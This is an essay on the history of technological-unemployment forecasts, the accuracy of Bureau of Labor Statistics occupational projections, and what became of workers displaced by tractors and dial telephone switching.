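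In 1937 the American recovery stopped while unemployment was still well over 10 percent. Hansen now argued that investment opportunities were running out because the frontier had closed, the population was growing more slowly, and the big waves of investment in electricity and cars had passed. He called this long-term lack of investment secular stagnation. Military spending then rose to more than 40 percent of national income during the war, and unemployment almost disappeared. Growth was unusually fast in the decades after the war, so the forecast was wrong. But governments had also begun to manage demand, and we don't know what would have happened if they hadn't.

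Economists' views on whdisplaced workers would find new jobs have followed the level of employment. In a history of the debate, Woirol (1996) finds that American economists agreed in the late 1920s that released purchasing power would reabsorb displaced workers, and in the 1930s that flexible prices would. By the middle to late 1940s, theorists had concluded that no mechanism guaranteed reabsorption. But by the early 1950s the profession was as confident as it had been in the late 1920s, because full employment and the new policies had removed the reason to worry.

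### Farms, factories and services

Meanwhile, three economists outside the United States were working out where the labor would go. In *The Clash of Progress and Security* (1935), Allan Fisher of New Zealand divided production into primary, such as farming, secondary, such as manufacturing, and tertiary, which includes services. Colin Clark, a British economist who had moved to Australia, found in *The Conditions of Economic Progress* (1940) that richer countries had a smaller share of their workers on farms and a larger share in services. The French economist Jean Fourastié considered the movement of workers into services the great hope of the twentieth century, which became the title of his 1949 book.

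Part of their reasoning was about demand. People who have enough to eat spend most of any extra income on manufactured goods, and as they grow richer, they spend more of it on services. The other part was about productivity. Machines had greatly increased what one farmer or factory worker could produce, but a barber takes about as long over a haircut as his grandfather did. If a town wants twice as many haircuts and each barber can give only a quarter more, it needs 60 percent more barbers.

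In American farming, by contrast, output grew by 1.4 percent a year between 1947 and 1964, far more slowly than productivity, and the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million.

Clark correctly forecast that workers would move into services, where more than 80 percent of American employees now work. His reasoning about productivity has held up less well, since machines have taken over a lot of service work too. Automatic switching had already replaced most of AT&T's telephone operators in many cities before his book appeared. The general forecast has no deadline, so its timing can't be scored.

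### Two American forecasts of the 1960s

In March 1964 a group of academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) believed that "cybernation", meaning the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, would produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labor.

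The committee pointed to recent unemployment, which had been at or above 5.5 percent throughout the decade. It estimated that counting people who had given up looking for work would raise the number of unemployed from four million to eight million. Of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962, it credited private industry with creating only about 200,000 "through its own efforts." It saw services as the exception, but said computers were starting to reach those too. If computers proved as effective there as many experts expected, the committee wrote, there would be "no significant job creation" in the private sector in coming years. It said a permanent class of poor and jobless people was already forming, and it wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income, whether or not they worked.

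This forecast failed quickly. Unemployment had fallen to about 4 percent by the beginning of 1966, and private employers added nearly 14 million jobs between 1964 and 1975. The number of people with jobs was rising fast, so the drop in unemployment can't be explained by people giving up looking for work. The committee had described a change that was already under way, which weakens the defense that its "if" had not yet been met because computers hadn't taken over service work.

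Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress a few months after the memorandum. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. They concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work," and that unemployment had been high because total spending had grown too slowly. Their reasoning was arithmetic:

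growth of output needed to hold unemployment steady = growth of productivity + growth of the labor force − decline in hours worked

The commission expected productivity to rise by about 2.8 percent a year and the labor force by about 1.9 percent. Working hours had been falling by 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year. On those figures, output had to grow by about 4.3 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising, and the American economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5 percent a year for long. The commission therefore wanted the government to use its budget and monetary policy to keep spending high. It also proposed public jobs for people whom nobody else would hire and a minimum family income, so it was less complacent than its slogan suggests.

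The two groups disagreed on a point that could be tested immediately. If machines had surpassed the abilities of less educated people, as the Ad Hoc Committee believed, higher spending should have done little to get them jobs. Congress cut taxes in 1964. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among workers with eight years of schooling or less, and from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates. The commission compared the labor market to a queue in which employers start at the front and reach the least educated only when they need more people. The figures fit that description much better than they fit the idea that the least educated were permanently shut out of work.

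But the commission also wrote that if unemployment crept up again, this would be "the fault of public policy" and not of technology. Anyone who accepts that in advance cannot treat any later unemployment rate as evidence that technology is to blame.

### The commission's forecast for 1975

The commission was much braver about where people would work. It published projections for 1975, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics had prepared, and the Bureau's later payroll counts show how they turned out:

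| Industry | Employees in 1964 (millions) | Projected for 1975 | Actual in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 17.3 | 19.7 | 18.3 |
| Construction | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Mining | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Transport and utilities | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Trade | 12.1 | 16.2 | 17.1 |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Other services | 8.6 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| Government | 9.6 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
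| Total outside farming | 58.2 | 75.9 | 76.9 |

The projected total was within 2 percent of the actual figure. The commission was right that every large industry outside farming would grow and that services would grow fastest, though it underestimated how fast. It expected services, including government, to provide 64 percent of jobs, and they provided about 68 percent. Manufacturing had the largest shortfall in jobs, but 1975 was a recession year. In 1974 factories had employed about 20 million people, slightly more than the projection.

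The projections assumed 3 percent unemployment, but the actual rate in 1975 was 8.5 percent. More people wanted jobs than the commission had expected, so its forecast of the number of jobs could be almost exactly right even though millions of people were unemployed.

### A foreseeable sector, unforeseeable job titles

The projections suggest that the broad sectors workers would move into were foreseeable even when the job titles were not. The commission expected more people to work in trade and services, but it could not have known that some of them would be social media managers. A reader of the economics website Econlib gives the barista as another example, a job that nobody would have expected the information age to produce.

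Sectors are easier to forecast than job titles, partly because spending habits change slowly as people get richer. Inventions also used to take a long time to become products. One study for the commission found that, across 20 major innovations, the average time from a basic discovery to a commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after the Second World War. The commission concluded that most inventions that would have a large economic effect by 1975 were already recognizable in 1966. Job titles depend more on details that nobody knows yet, such as which product will become popular and how companies will divide the work of selling it.

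A forecaster who can't name the new jobs may still be able to predict their sector and its rough size, as the commission did nine years ahead.

Its success is less impressive than it looks because "services" covers nearly everything except farming, mining, building and manufacturing. If farms and factories shed workers who then find other jobs, most of those jobs have to be in services. The share of workers in services can rise even when nobody finds a new job. In an economy with 40 people in factories and 60 in services, if the factories dismiss 20 people and the services hire none of them, the share in services rises from 60 to 75 percent of those still working, while a fifth of the original workforce is unemployed.

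Clark's comparison of shares therefore could not show that there would be enough work. The commission's forecast was easier to prove wrong because it gave numbers of jobs. The commission expected services and government to add about 14 million jobs, and they added about 17 million.

The commission also estimated its numbers largely by extending the trends of the previous two decades. It explained that it did this because it saw no sharp break in technical progress and thought one unlikely in the next ten years. That judgment was correct, but the method would not have predicted a break if one had been coming.

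Knowing which sector will add jobs is also not enough to predict who will get them. The commission calculated that if nonwhite workers kept only the share of each occupation that they had in 1964, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate. If they kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace, it would still be about two and a half times the national rate. Many of those workers had left the farms, and the fastest-growing jobs were professional and technical.

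### Forecasts since the 1990s

Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer, argued in *The End of Work* (1995) that information technology would cause a massive and lasting decline in jobs. According to Econlib, he suggested that machines could eventually eliminate as many as two-thirds of existing jobs. Because that forecast has no deadline, it can't yet be proved wrong. But the decline he predicted had not appeared by 2025, when about 80 percent of Americans aged 25 to 54 had jobs, about the same share as in 1995.

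Econlib's article replies to Rifkin with a list of occupations that it says did not exist in 1990, led by software developers and programmers. About 4.8 million people in the United States now work in computer occupations. But companies employed programmers long before 1990, so much of this is growth in an old occupation. That growth still counts toward the employment version of the new-jobs argument because it is paid human work, but it doesn't show that the work was unforeseeable. Anyone looking at computers in 1990 could have guessed that demand for programmers would grow.

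In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They were estimating what computers could do, not how many people would lose their jobs. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, calls their predictions wrong because most of the occupations they considered most at risk have grown. A fair test would instead measure how much of the work in those occupations machines can do by 2033.

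R Street's other examples have clearer deadlines. In 2015 the research company Gartner predicted that automation would take a third of all jobs within ten years. R Street considers this completely wrong, and total employment shows no such loss. Total employment is an imperfect test, though, because new jobs offset the ones lost to automation.

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would take over the field within five years. Ten years later, American radiologists are in great demand, and R Street puts their average pay at more than $500,000. Hinton was wrong about the date, though AI could still take over the field eventually. The date mattered because a student who took his advice in 2016 would have given up a well-paid career.

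The best-designed forecast on R Street's list is a 2016 bet between Ethan Mollick, who studies AI, and the economist Rob Seamans. Mollick bet that robots would take half of all American warehouse jobs within ten years, leaving 450,000. They agreed on an industry, a number and a date, so there was little to argue about afterwards. Warehouses now employ about 1.8 million people, four times Mollick's figure.

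Amazon's warehouses are a more informative case than radiology because the robots did arrive. Econlib reports that Amazon has more than a million robots and 1.5 million employees, nearly double the number it employed in 2019. Demand for deliveries evidently grew faster than the robots saved labor. But some of those deliveries replaced trips to shops, which also employ people, so growth in warehouse jobs doesn't by itself show that total employment grew.

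### Scorecard

| Forecast | Deadline | Direction | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slichter (1928): permanent technological unemployment | None | Wrong by the 1940s | No number | No date |
| Keynes (1930): living standards four to eight times higher | 2030 | Right | Right | Right |
| Keynes (1930): a 15-hour week | About 2030 | Right | Far too large a fall | Far too early |
| Hansen (late 1930s): lasting shortage of investment | None | Wrong after the war | No number | No date |
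| Fisher, Clark and Fourastié (1935–49): workers move into services | None | Right | Not scored | No date |
| Ad Hoc Committee (1964): no significant new private jobs | "Coming years" | Wrong | Wrong by millions | Wrong |
| National Commission (1966): jobs by industry | 1975 | Right | Total close, services too low | Right |
| Rifkin (1995): up to two-thirds of jobs eliminated | None | Wrong so far | Far off so far | No date |
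| Frey and Osborne (2013): 47 percent of jobs at high risk | Perhaps 2023–33 | Not a forecast of job losses | Not scored | Not scored |
| Gartner (2015): a third of jobs automated | 2025 | No fall in total employment | Apparently far too high | Apparently wrong |
| Hinton (2016): AI takes over radiology | 2021 | Wrong so far | Wrong so far | Wrong |
| Mollick (2016): half of warehouse jobs gone | 2026 | Wrong | Too low by a factor of four | Wrong |

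The forecasters on this list who expected displaced workers to move into services did well, while those who expected machines to leave too little work did badly. The commission's forecast was the most detailed and among the most accurate. This is evidence for the employment version of the new-jobs argument, because if the economy couldn't replace lost work, at least some of the pessimists would probably have been right by now.

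The twelve rows are weaker evidence than they seem, because these forecasts are famous, and people are more likely to repeat a predicted disaster that never happened than a dull prediction that came true. R Street collected its examples to show that pessimists are unreliable, and it did not look for optimists who had promised a region new jobs that never came. To find out how often each side is right, somebody would have to collect every forecast published in a given period before knowing how any of them turned out.

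Forecasts of joblessness also tend to appear when many people are already out of work. Küsters and Schneider found that articles mentioning technological unemployment were most common in the 1930s, rose again in the 1960s and 1970s, and returned after 2010. Slumps usually end, so a forecaster who mistakes a slump for a permanent change will usually be wrong, even if machines are destroying jobs faster than before. Most of the forecasts also concern the United States. If something particular to that country kept employment high, all the pessimists would have been wrong for the same reason, and their failures should count as little more than one.

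The outcomes also don't show why the jobs appeared. In 1938 one economist might have believed that cheaper goods would create enough new work automatically, and another that only a surge of public spending would do it. Both could cite the full employment of 1944 as evidence that they were right. Neisser, writing during the war, thought that popular opinion greatly exaggerated technological unemployment, but he refused to treat the unemployment figures as a test of the theory. He compared doing so to rejecting the law of gravity because few people are seen falling toward the center of the earth. Other forces can keep employment up, just as they keep people from falling.

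Periods when productivity rose faster than spending are the most useful for separating the two explanations. Between 1953 and 1960, American output grew by only 2.4 percent a year, and unemployment rose from 2.9 to about 5.6 percent. New work did not appear fast enough on its own to prevent that rise. But weak spending also eliminates jobs that machines haven't affected, so even these years don't show how many of the unemployed had lost their work to machines.

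## Official projections, occupation by occupation

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which prepared the National Commission's projections for 1975, still projects employment by occupation. It now does so ten years ahead for about 800 occupations, and it has checked many of its past projections against what happened. These projections avoid the bias in a list of famous forecasts because the Bureau publishes one for every occupation it covers, such as upholsterers, whether or not anyone will remember it.

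### How the Bureau makes a projection

Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, describes the procedure:

1. The Bureau projects the population, the share of people who have or want a job, and total output.
2. It estimates what consumers and foreign buyers will want from each industry.
3. It works out how many workers each industry needs to produce that.
4. It divides each industry's workers among occupations.

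In 2019, for example, flight attendants made up 25.8 percent of the workers in scheduled air transportation. If the Bureau expected airlines to employ 500,000 people and saw no reason for that share to change, it would project 129,000 flight attendants. Where its analysts expect technology to change a share, they adjust it. The projection for an occupation adds up all the industries that employ it:

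workers in an occupation = sum over industries of (workers in the industry × the occupation's share of them)

The total number of jobs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) depends largely on an assumption of full employment in the target year, so the total rises when more people want jobs. The projections therefore can't show a general shortage of work, even if machines were to cause one. That makes them useless as evidence for the employment version of the new-jobs argument, but they can still show how well anyone foresees the kinds of work people will do.

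The participation rate, meaning the share of people aged 16 and over who have or want a job, comes closest to a forecast of whether adults will work. Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, found that the Bureau had projected a rate of 69.0 percent for 2000, while the actual rate was 67.2 percent. Assuming no change from the 1988 rate of 65.9 percent would have been more accurate. The labor force projection was almost exactly right, at 141.1 million people against 140.9 million, but only because the Census Bureau had underestimated the population, which offset the error in the participation rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics left the labor force out of its newest evaluations, published in April 2026 (*Projections Evaluations Homepage*).

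### How the Bureau grades itself

The Bureau of Labor Statistics needs a comparison to interpret its projections' scores, but nobody else makes independent projections for so many occupations. It therefore compares its projections with those of a naive model, which its *Methods of Projections Evaluation* defines as one that is simple to estimate. This model assumes that each occupation keeps its current share of total employment.

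Suppose clerks are 30 percent of workers, nurses 20 percent and everyone else 50 percent, and ten years later the shares are 24, 26 and 50. The naive model, which assumes no change, is off by 6 points for clerks and 6 for nurses, or 12 in total. That error equals the change in the mix of jobs. If the Bureau had projected 28, 22 and 50, it would be off by 8 points, a third less than the naive model. This reduction gives a rough idea of how much of the change the Bureau foresaw.

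The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2002–12 and its successors for 2004–14, 2006–16, 2008–18, 2012–22 and 2014–24. The Bureau did not evaluate its 2010–20 projections because of the pandemic. The last two columns give the Bureau's total error and then the naive model's, in percentage points.

| Decade | Growth in employment, projected / actual | Right about growth or decline | Right about faster-than-average growth | Error, major groups | Error, detailed occupations |
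|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–12 | 14.8% / 0.9% | 84% | 57% | 6.7 / 11.1 | Not published |
| 2004–14 | 13.0% / 3.4% | 82% | 58% | 5.3 / 9.5 | 13.6 / 15.6 |
| 2006–16 | 10.4% / 3.6% | 78% | 57% | 6.7 / 9.6 | 14.5 / 15.8 |
| 2008–18 | 10.1% / 6.7% | 78% | 52% | 8.1 / 9.4 | 14.7 / 15.8 |
| 2012–22 | 10.8% / 13.2% | 77% (groups only) | 67% (groups only) | 8.7 / 10.1 | 17.1 / 17.8 |
| 2014–24 | 6.5% / 12.9% | 86% (groups only) | Not published | 9.6 / 11.5 | 19.6 / 21.1 |

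The large errors in total growth before 2012 are mostly due to the recession of 2007–09, so we can learn little from them about technology. The errors in the mix of jobs are more informative. The Bureau beat the naive model every time, but its error was 14 to 44 percent smaller for major groups and only 4 to 13 percent smaller for detailed occupations.

For 2008–18, the Bureau was right 52 percent of the time about which occupations would grow faster than the economy. A coin toss would do about as well if half of all occupations grew faster than average. The Bureau was right much more often about whether occupations would grow or decline, but most occupations grow, so always predicting growth would usually be right too.

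*1995 BLS Projections* (Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri, 1997) evaluated the Bureau's 1984–95 projections for 348 occupations, of which 231 grew and 117 shrank. The Bureau had projected growth for 215 of the 231 but decline for only 37 of the 117. It therefore got the direction of change right for 72 percent of the occupations, whereas predicting growth for all of them would have been right for 66 percent. Most of the Bureau's apparent success came from the general rise in employment.

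### Groups are easier than occupations

The same evaluation shows a much better record for major groups:

| Major group | Projected change, 1984–95 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and managers | +19.9% | +33.1% |
| Professionals | +20.6% | +35.9% |
| Technicians | +29.1% | +28.5% |
| Marketing and sales | +21.3% | +31.1% |
| Administrative support | +10.5% | +20.5% |
| Services | +20.1% | +28.6% |
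| Farming, forestry and fishing | −4.1% | −0.5% |
| Precision production, craft and repair | +12.2% | +5.6% |
| Operators, fabricators and laborers | +7.4% | +9.2% |

The Bureau got the direction right for all nine, and its employment projection for each was within about 11 percent of the actual figure. For the 348 detailed occupations, the average error was about 24 percent.

Groups of occupations are easier to project than single occupations, partly because errors within a group cancel out. The Bureau expected the number of computer programmers to rise from 440,000 to 782,000, but it reached only 559,000. It expected the number of computer systems analysts, engineers and scientists to rise from 306,000 to 503,000, but it reached 860,000. The first projection was about 40 percent too high and the second about 40 percent too low. The combined projection was 1.29 million people and the actual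 total was 1.42 million, an error of 9 percent. The Bureau foresaw that computers would need many more specialists, but not which jobs those specialists would do.

The Bureau's analysts knew that word-processing equipment would reduce the need for typists, but they underestimated by how much. There were 922,000 typists and word processors in 1984, and the Bureau expected 954,000 in 1995. The actual number in 1995 was 662,000, so the projection was 292,000, or 44 percent, too high.

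The evaluation recalculated the projections with one part corrected at a time to find the source of each error. The Bureau's error for typists would have been even larger, at 56 percent, if it had known how many people each industry would employ, but only 8 percent if it had known what share of each industry's workers would be typists. So the Bureau mainly misjudged how employers would use the machines.

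The Bureau did much better with medical assistants. It projected that their number would grow by 62.5 percent, from 126,000 to 204,000, and the actual increase was 70.6 percent. Here too, some errors canceled out, because health care employed more people than expected but medical assistants made up a somewhat smaller share of its workers. Health occupations aren't always so predictable. The Bureau expected the number of emergency medical technicians to grow by 5 percent, but the number more than doubled.

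### Large misses and broken trends

For its later projections, covering 1988–2000, the Bureau of Labor Statistics sorted occupations into six categories, from "decline" to "much faster than average" growth. According to the Bureau's *Assessing the 1988-2000 employment growth projections* (2003), 87 of 338 occupations ended up in the projected category and another 100 were one category away. But 49 were three categories away, 16 were four away, and 12 were five away. Those 12 either declined when the Bureau had expected very fast growth, or the reverse.

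Stekler and Thomas found that only six of the 20 occupations the Bureau expected to grow fastest were among the 20 that did. The average error for detailed occupations was 45 percent, but it falls to 15 percent when larger occupations are given more weight, because the worst errors were in small ones. The lower figure is somewhat reassuring for a government planning how many college places it needs, but not for a student training for a small occupation.

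An earlier set of projections had erred mostly toward less skilled work. Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, examined the Bureau's 1981 projections for the years to 1990. The Bureau had expected professional, technical and managerial jobs to provide 28 percent of employment growth, but by 1989 they had provided 52 percent. Machine operators, laborers and service workers provided 9 percent instead of the projected 34 percent. Some analysts had relied partly on these projections when predicting that technology would shift employment toward less skilled work.

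Simply extending past trends was more accurate than the Bureau's projections in the 1980s but less accurate in the 1990s. Bishop and Carter extended the 1972–80 trend in each major group's share of employment to 1989, and their average error was 6.5 percent, about half the Bureau's. When Stekler and Thomas extended the growth rates of 1976–88 to 2000, the average error for major groups was 13.8 percent, more than twice the Bureau's 5.9 percent. To choose the better method each time, a forecaster would have had to know in advance whether past trends would continue.

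Bishop and Carter's own extrapolation missed the slowdown in clerical jobs. They blamed the slowdown on the microcomputer. Businesses had bought only about 600,000 microcomputers by the end of 1980, too few to have affected the trend they extrapolated. Extrapolation fails when a big change is about to happen but, as they put it, "has not yet gotten off the ground."

More recent projections have been somewhat informative. Atalay calculated that the Bureau's projections accounted for about 26 percent of the variation in occupations' growth between 2010 and 2019, and 16 percent in the decade before. Frey and Osborne's automation estimates alone accounted for 18.5 percent of the variation in 2010–19, so they were useful for ranking occupations. Together, the two sets of predictions accounted for about a third. The unexplained variation includes surprises such as telemarketers, whose numbers fell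 by almost half after the Bureau had projected 7 percent growth.

### Data scientists and other missing titles

Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, reports that the number of data scientists grew by 553 percent, against a projection of 23 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' published tables don't confirm this comparison. The official list of occupations had no separate entry for data scientists until its 2018 revision, so any ten-year projection that had ended by 2024 must have been for a different category, probably the leftover category of mathematical occupations. Even in the Bureau's projections for 2019–29, data scientists shared a line with "mathematical science occupations, all other."

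The Bureau did underestimate them, though. Atalay found that mathematical science workers as a whole grew much faster than projected in the 2010s. The Bureau later counted about 169,000 data scientists in 2022 and projected 59,400 more by 2032, for a total of about 228,000. By 2024 there were already about 246,000. Some of them may have been statisticians or analysts with new job titles, so the amount of new work could have grown less than the number of people with the title.

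The Bureau's method can't project an occupation that isn't on its list. The method starts with the number of people in each occupation today, and an unlisted occupation has no starting number and no share of any industry. If people start doing a new kind of work, the Bureau counts them in an existing category until the next revision of the list.

This also makes the evaluations less informative about new work. For 2012–22, the Bureau compared only occupations whose definitions had not changed. It dropped any that the revision had split, merged or created, which matter most to the new-jobs argument. For 2014–24, it converted the new categories back into the old ones so that it could include all workers, but it still didn't count a new title as something it had failed to foresee.

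The record therefore supports the claim that job titles are unforeseeable, and to a large extent that the sizes of already titled occupations are too, but it doesn't support the claim for broad groups. The Bureau of Labor Statistics can still misjudge whole sectors, though. Its *Industry Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 shows that its projection for health care and social assistance was within 3 percent, but transportation and warehousing employed 1.9 million more people than projected.

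If the Bureau failed to foresee the decline of two-thirds of the occupations that shrank between 1984 and 1995, pessimists' lists of the jobs that AI will eliminate deserve as much suspicion as lists of the jobs it will create.

### How the Bureau treats AI

The Bureau changes its projections for a new technology only when it has convincing evidence. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) gives two earlier examples. When digital cameras were replacing film, the Bureau projected that the number of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014. It fell by two-thirds, from 86,300 to 28,800. In the 2010s the Bureau made no adjustment for self-driving trucks, and the number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023. The caution that proved right for trucks had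 led the Bureau to project only about a third of the actual decline in photographic process workers.

In August 2026 the Bureau projected that employment would grow from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. It expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs, partly because of AI, and the number of data scientists to grow by 34.6 percent. It also introduced categories for comparing occupations' exposure to AI. But it still assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and it warns that if progress is much faster, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results."

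The Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* defends this assumption by arguing that employers take time to work out how to use new technology. That has usually been true. But because the Bureau assumes full employment, if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, it would project higher output and the same number of jobs. Its projection of 176.2 million jobs is therefore not evidence that AI will leave enough work for people. If employment is far lower than projected, the Bureau could report that the economy was not at full employment, as it did after the 2007–09 recession. Somebody else would have to find out whether machines were the reason.

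## What happened to the workers who were displaced

The Bureau's tables show how many typists' jobs disappeared, but not what the typists did next. To learn that, researchers have to follow the same people over time, which was long impractical because the American census has no identity numbers linking people from one census to the next. Researchers now match people across censuses by name, birth year and birthplace, or by using family trees, so they can check whether a farmhand in 1910 had a job in 1930.

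Tracking what happened to displaced workers is the most direct way to test the claim that they will get the new jobs, since national employment figures can't show who got those jobs.

### Tractors

The decline of farm work is the optimists' favorite example, and tractors were one of its causes. The United States had about 3,000 tractors in 1910. Henry Ford began mass-producing a cheap one in 1917, and farms had about a million tractors by 1930 and 1.5 million by 1940. Olmstead's *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* describes a long stage in which farms used both tractors and horses, largely because early tractors couldn't do every farm task.

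Eisner (2021), in *Essays on Labor and Employment in the Macroeconomy*, quotes an official estimate that by 1944 tractors were saving 1.7 billion hours of work a year, compared with 1917–21. Nearly half of the saving came from no longer caring for horses and mules. At 2,000 hours per worker, the total equals 850,000 workers, or about 8 percent of the labor that farming needed. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, call this a lower bound, because farm workers typically put in only 1,640 to 1,790 hours a year. At 1,700 hours, the saving equals a million workers. These figures don't show how many people had to leave farming, because a farmer who no longer had to feed horses could keep farming.

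Eisner followed individual men in the Midwest from the 1910 census to those of 1930 and 1940. She estimated how tractors affected them by using differences in the crops their counties grew in 1910. Early tractors sat too low to drive over growing corn. They could do 77 percent of the tasks in growing small grains such as wheat, but only 38 percent for crops planted in rows, so counties that already grew a lot of small grains tended to get more tractors. Simply comparing places with many tractors to places with few wouldn't have worked, because productive farms were probably more likely to buy tractors and also to hire more people.

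Adult farm workers in counties with more tractors were less likely to have any job in 1930. Most of those without a job had left the labor force. Farm workers in these counties showed no strong tendency to move away, and tractors did not make them more likely to take factory jobs. By 1940, more than twenty years after Ford's tractor came on the market, the effect on employment was smaller but still there.

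The results for boys were very different. Farm boys who were under 18 in 1910 were more likely to be working in agriculture in 1930 if their county had taken up tractors. Boys who did not live on farms were less likely to go into farming if their county had taken up tractors. Tractors seem to have caused both differences. Eisner's explanation is that mechanized farming needed new skills, which the young could learn more easily than their fathers. Farmers' sons may also have had better farms to inherit.

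Eisner leaves open whether staying made these farm boys better or worse off. By 1940 they earned less in wages and were less likely to have attended high school than farm boys from counties with fewer tractors, but they had more income from other sources, which matters a lot for farm owners.

Eisner (2019) estimated in an earlier draft, *Have Robots Taken All of Our Jobs Before?*, that for every farm resident exposed to tractors, 0.4 residents had moved off the farm by 1930 and 0.5 by 1940, while manufacturing gained 0.2 jobs. Those 0.2 jobs could have been enough, because farm residents include children and others who didn't work. The estimates also seem to imply a mass departure, which is hard to reconcile with the later finding that individuals mostly stayed put. If the draft's figures are changes in county totals, part of the explanation may be that a farm population also shrinks when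 fewer newcomers replace the people who retire or die.

The decline of farming is weaker support for the new-jobs argument than it looks. Young people left farms in large numbers, even in counties with few tractors. Some economists think growing demand for workers in the cities drew them away more than machines drove them out. A young man who left a farm in 1920 for a better-paid factory job had not lost his work to a machine, so we can learn little from his success about men who had.

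Eisner used crops to predict where tractors went, but she found that wheat and corn counties still differed in other ways. She adjusted for many of these differences, including the price of farmland, which boomed during the First World War and then collapsed. But if wheat farmers fared worse than corn farmers in the 1920s, some of the harm she attributes to tractors may have come from growing wheat. Her sample also leaves out women and the South, where machines and chemicals replaced hand labor in the cotton fields after the Second World War and millions of workers left.

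The 1930s were a particularly bad time to lose a farm job. Boone and Wilse-Samson's *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration* found that many Americans went back to the land during the Great Depression, mostly to farms with little machinery. Mechanized farms were cutting jobs at the same time, and many of the workers they let go ended up in subsistence farming or close to it. Subsistence farmers had work, so they count as successes for the employment version of the argument, but their incomes would probably have failed any test of comparable pay.

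Morin found a similar pattern in industry in *The Labor Market Consequences of Technology Adoption*. Cheaper electricity reduced concrete plants' demand for labor without increasing their output, and the effect was stronger in counties where the Depression was worse. Both results fit Hansen's view that workers find new jobs mainly in booms.

### Telephone operators

The best evidence comes from telephone operators, whose work machines took over one city at a time. In 1920 operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. They made up about half the workforce of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network and was about to become the country's largest employer. Nearly all of them were white women born in the United States, and most were under 26. Turnover was as high as 40 percent a year. Although only about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women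 were operators at any one time, perhaps one in seven of those born around 1900 did the job at some point.

Dial telephones and mechanical switches let callers connect their own calls. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, argue that AT&T adopted them because the network was becoming too complicated to run by hand, as each new subscriber was another person whom all the others might call. The motive matters for the study because if AT&T had automated the cities where workers were scarce, its former operators would have found jobs easily for that reason alone.

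The change took a few minutes, and similar towns made it at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross worked out the dates from AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles. They focused on 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by the 1940 census, and compared what happened in the cities that switched with what happened in the rest.

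Autor and colleagues cite a drop of 50 to 80 percent for all operators after a switch, but the original study reports it only for white, American-born women aged 16 to 25. The distinction matters because telephone companies still needed operators for long-distance calls and emergencies, and they preferred experienced women. Between 1930 and 1940, the number of operators in the American telephone industry fell only from 182,000 to 153,000. The number of young women among them fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of other operators rose from about 74,000 to 110,000. Because so many operators left every year, the companies could shrink their workforce largely by not replacing them.

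#### The women who already had the job

Most women changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross traced individual operators using FamilySearch, a genealogy website on which people link their ancestors' census records. They followed about 27,000 operators to the next census and compared each one, where possible, with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhood. They also compared cities that switched with cities that did not.

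Operators whose city switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators at the next census. Most of these women would have left the job within ten years anyway, so the drop was much smaller than the near-disappearance of the job for beginners. It still amounted to about a third of those who would have stayed. Few of the displaced operators moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to private switchboards in hotels and offices.

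Women who were already over 25 did worst. They were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working, which accounts for more than half of the operating jobs that this age group lost. For younger women the effect on employment was smaller and less certain. Former operators who still had jobs tended to be in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would otherwise have had. Feigenbaum and Gross measured this by the typical pay of each occupation in 1940, because earlier censuses did not ask about wages, so they couldn't see whether a former operator earned less than other women in her new occupation.

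In 1933, Ethel Best of the US Women's Bureau reported on a survey of 78 telephone operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year after the job losses, the telephone company had taken back 18 of them and 33 had found work in other industries, such as shops, offices and factories. In total, 65 percent had jobs. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before, even though telephone companies had asked local businesses to help the operators find work.

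#### The women who came later

Young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have jobs as young women in other cities. They were also no more likely to be in school or married. The following table gives the estimated change in what working women did, in percentage points:

| Occupation | Aged 16–25 | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.51 | −1.88 | −1.16 |
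| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.52 | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant worker | +0.81 | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Beauty parlor worker | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Sales clerk | +0.08 | +0.18 | −0.02 |
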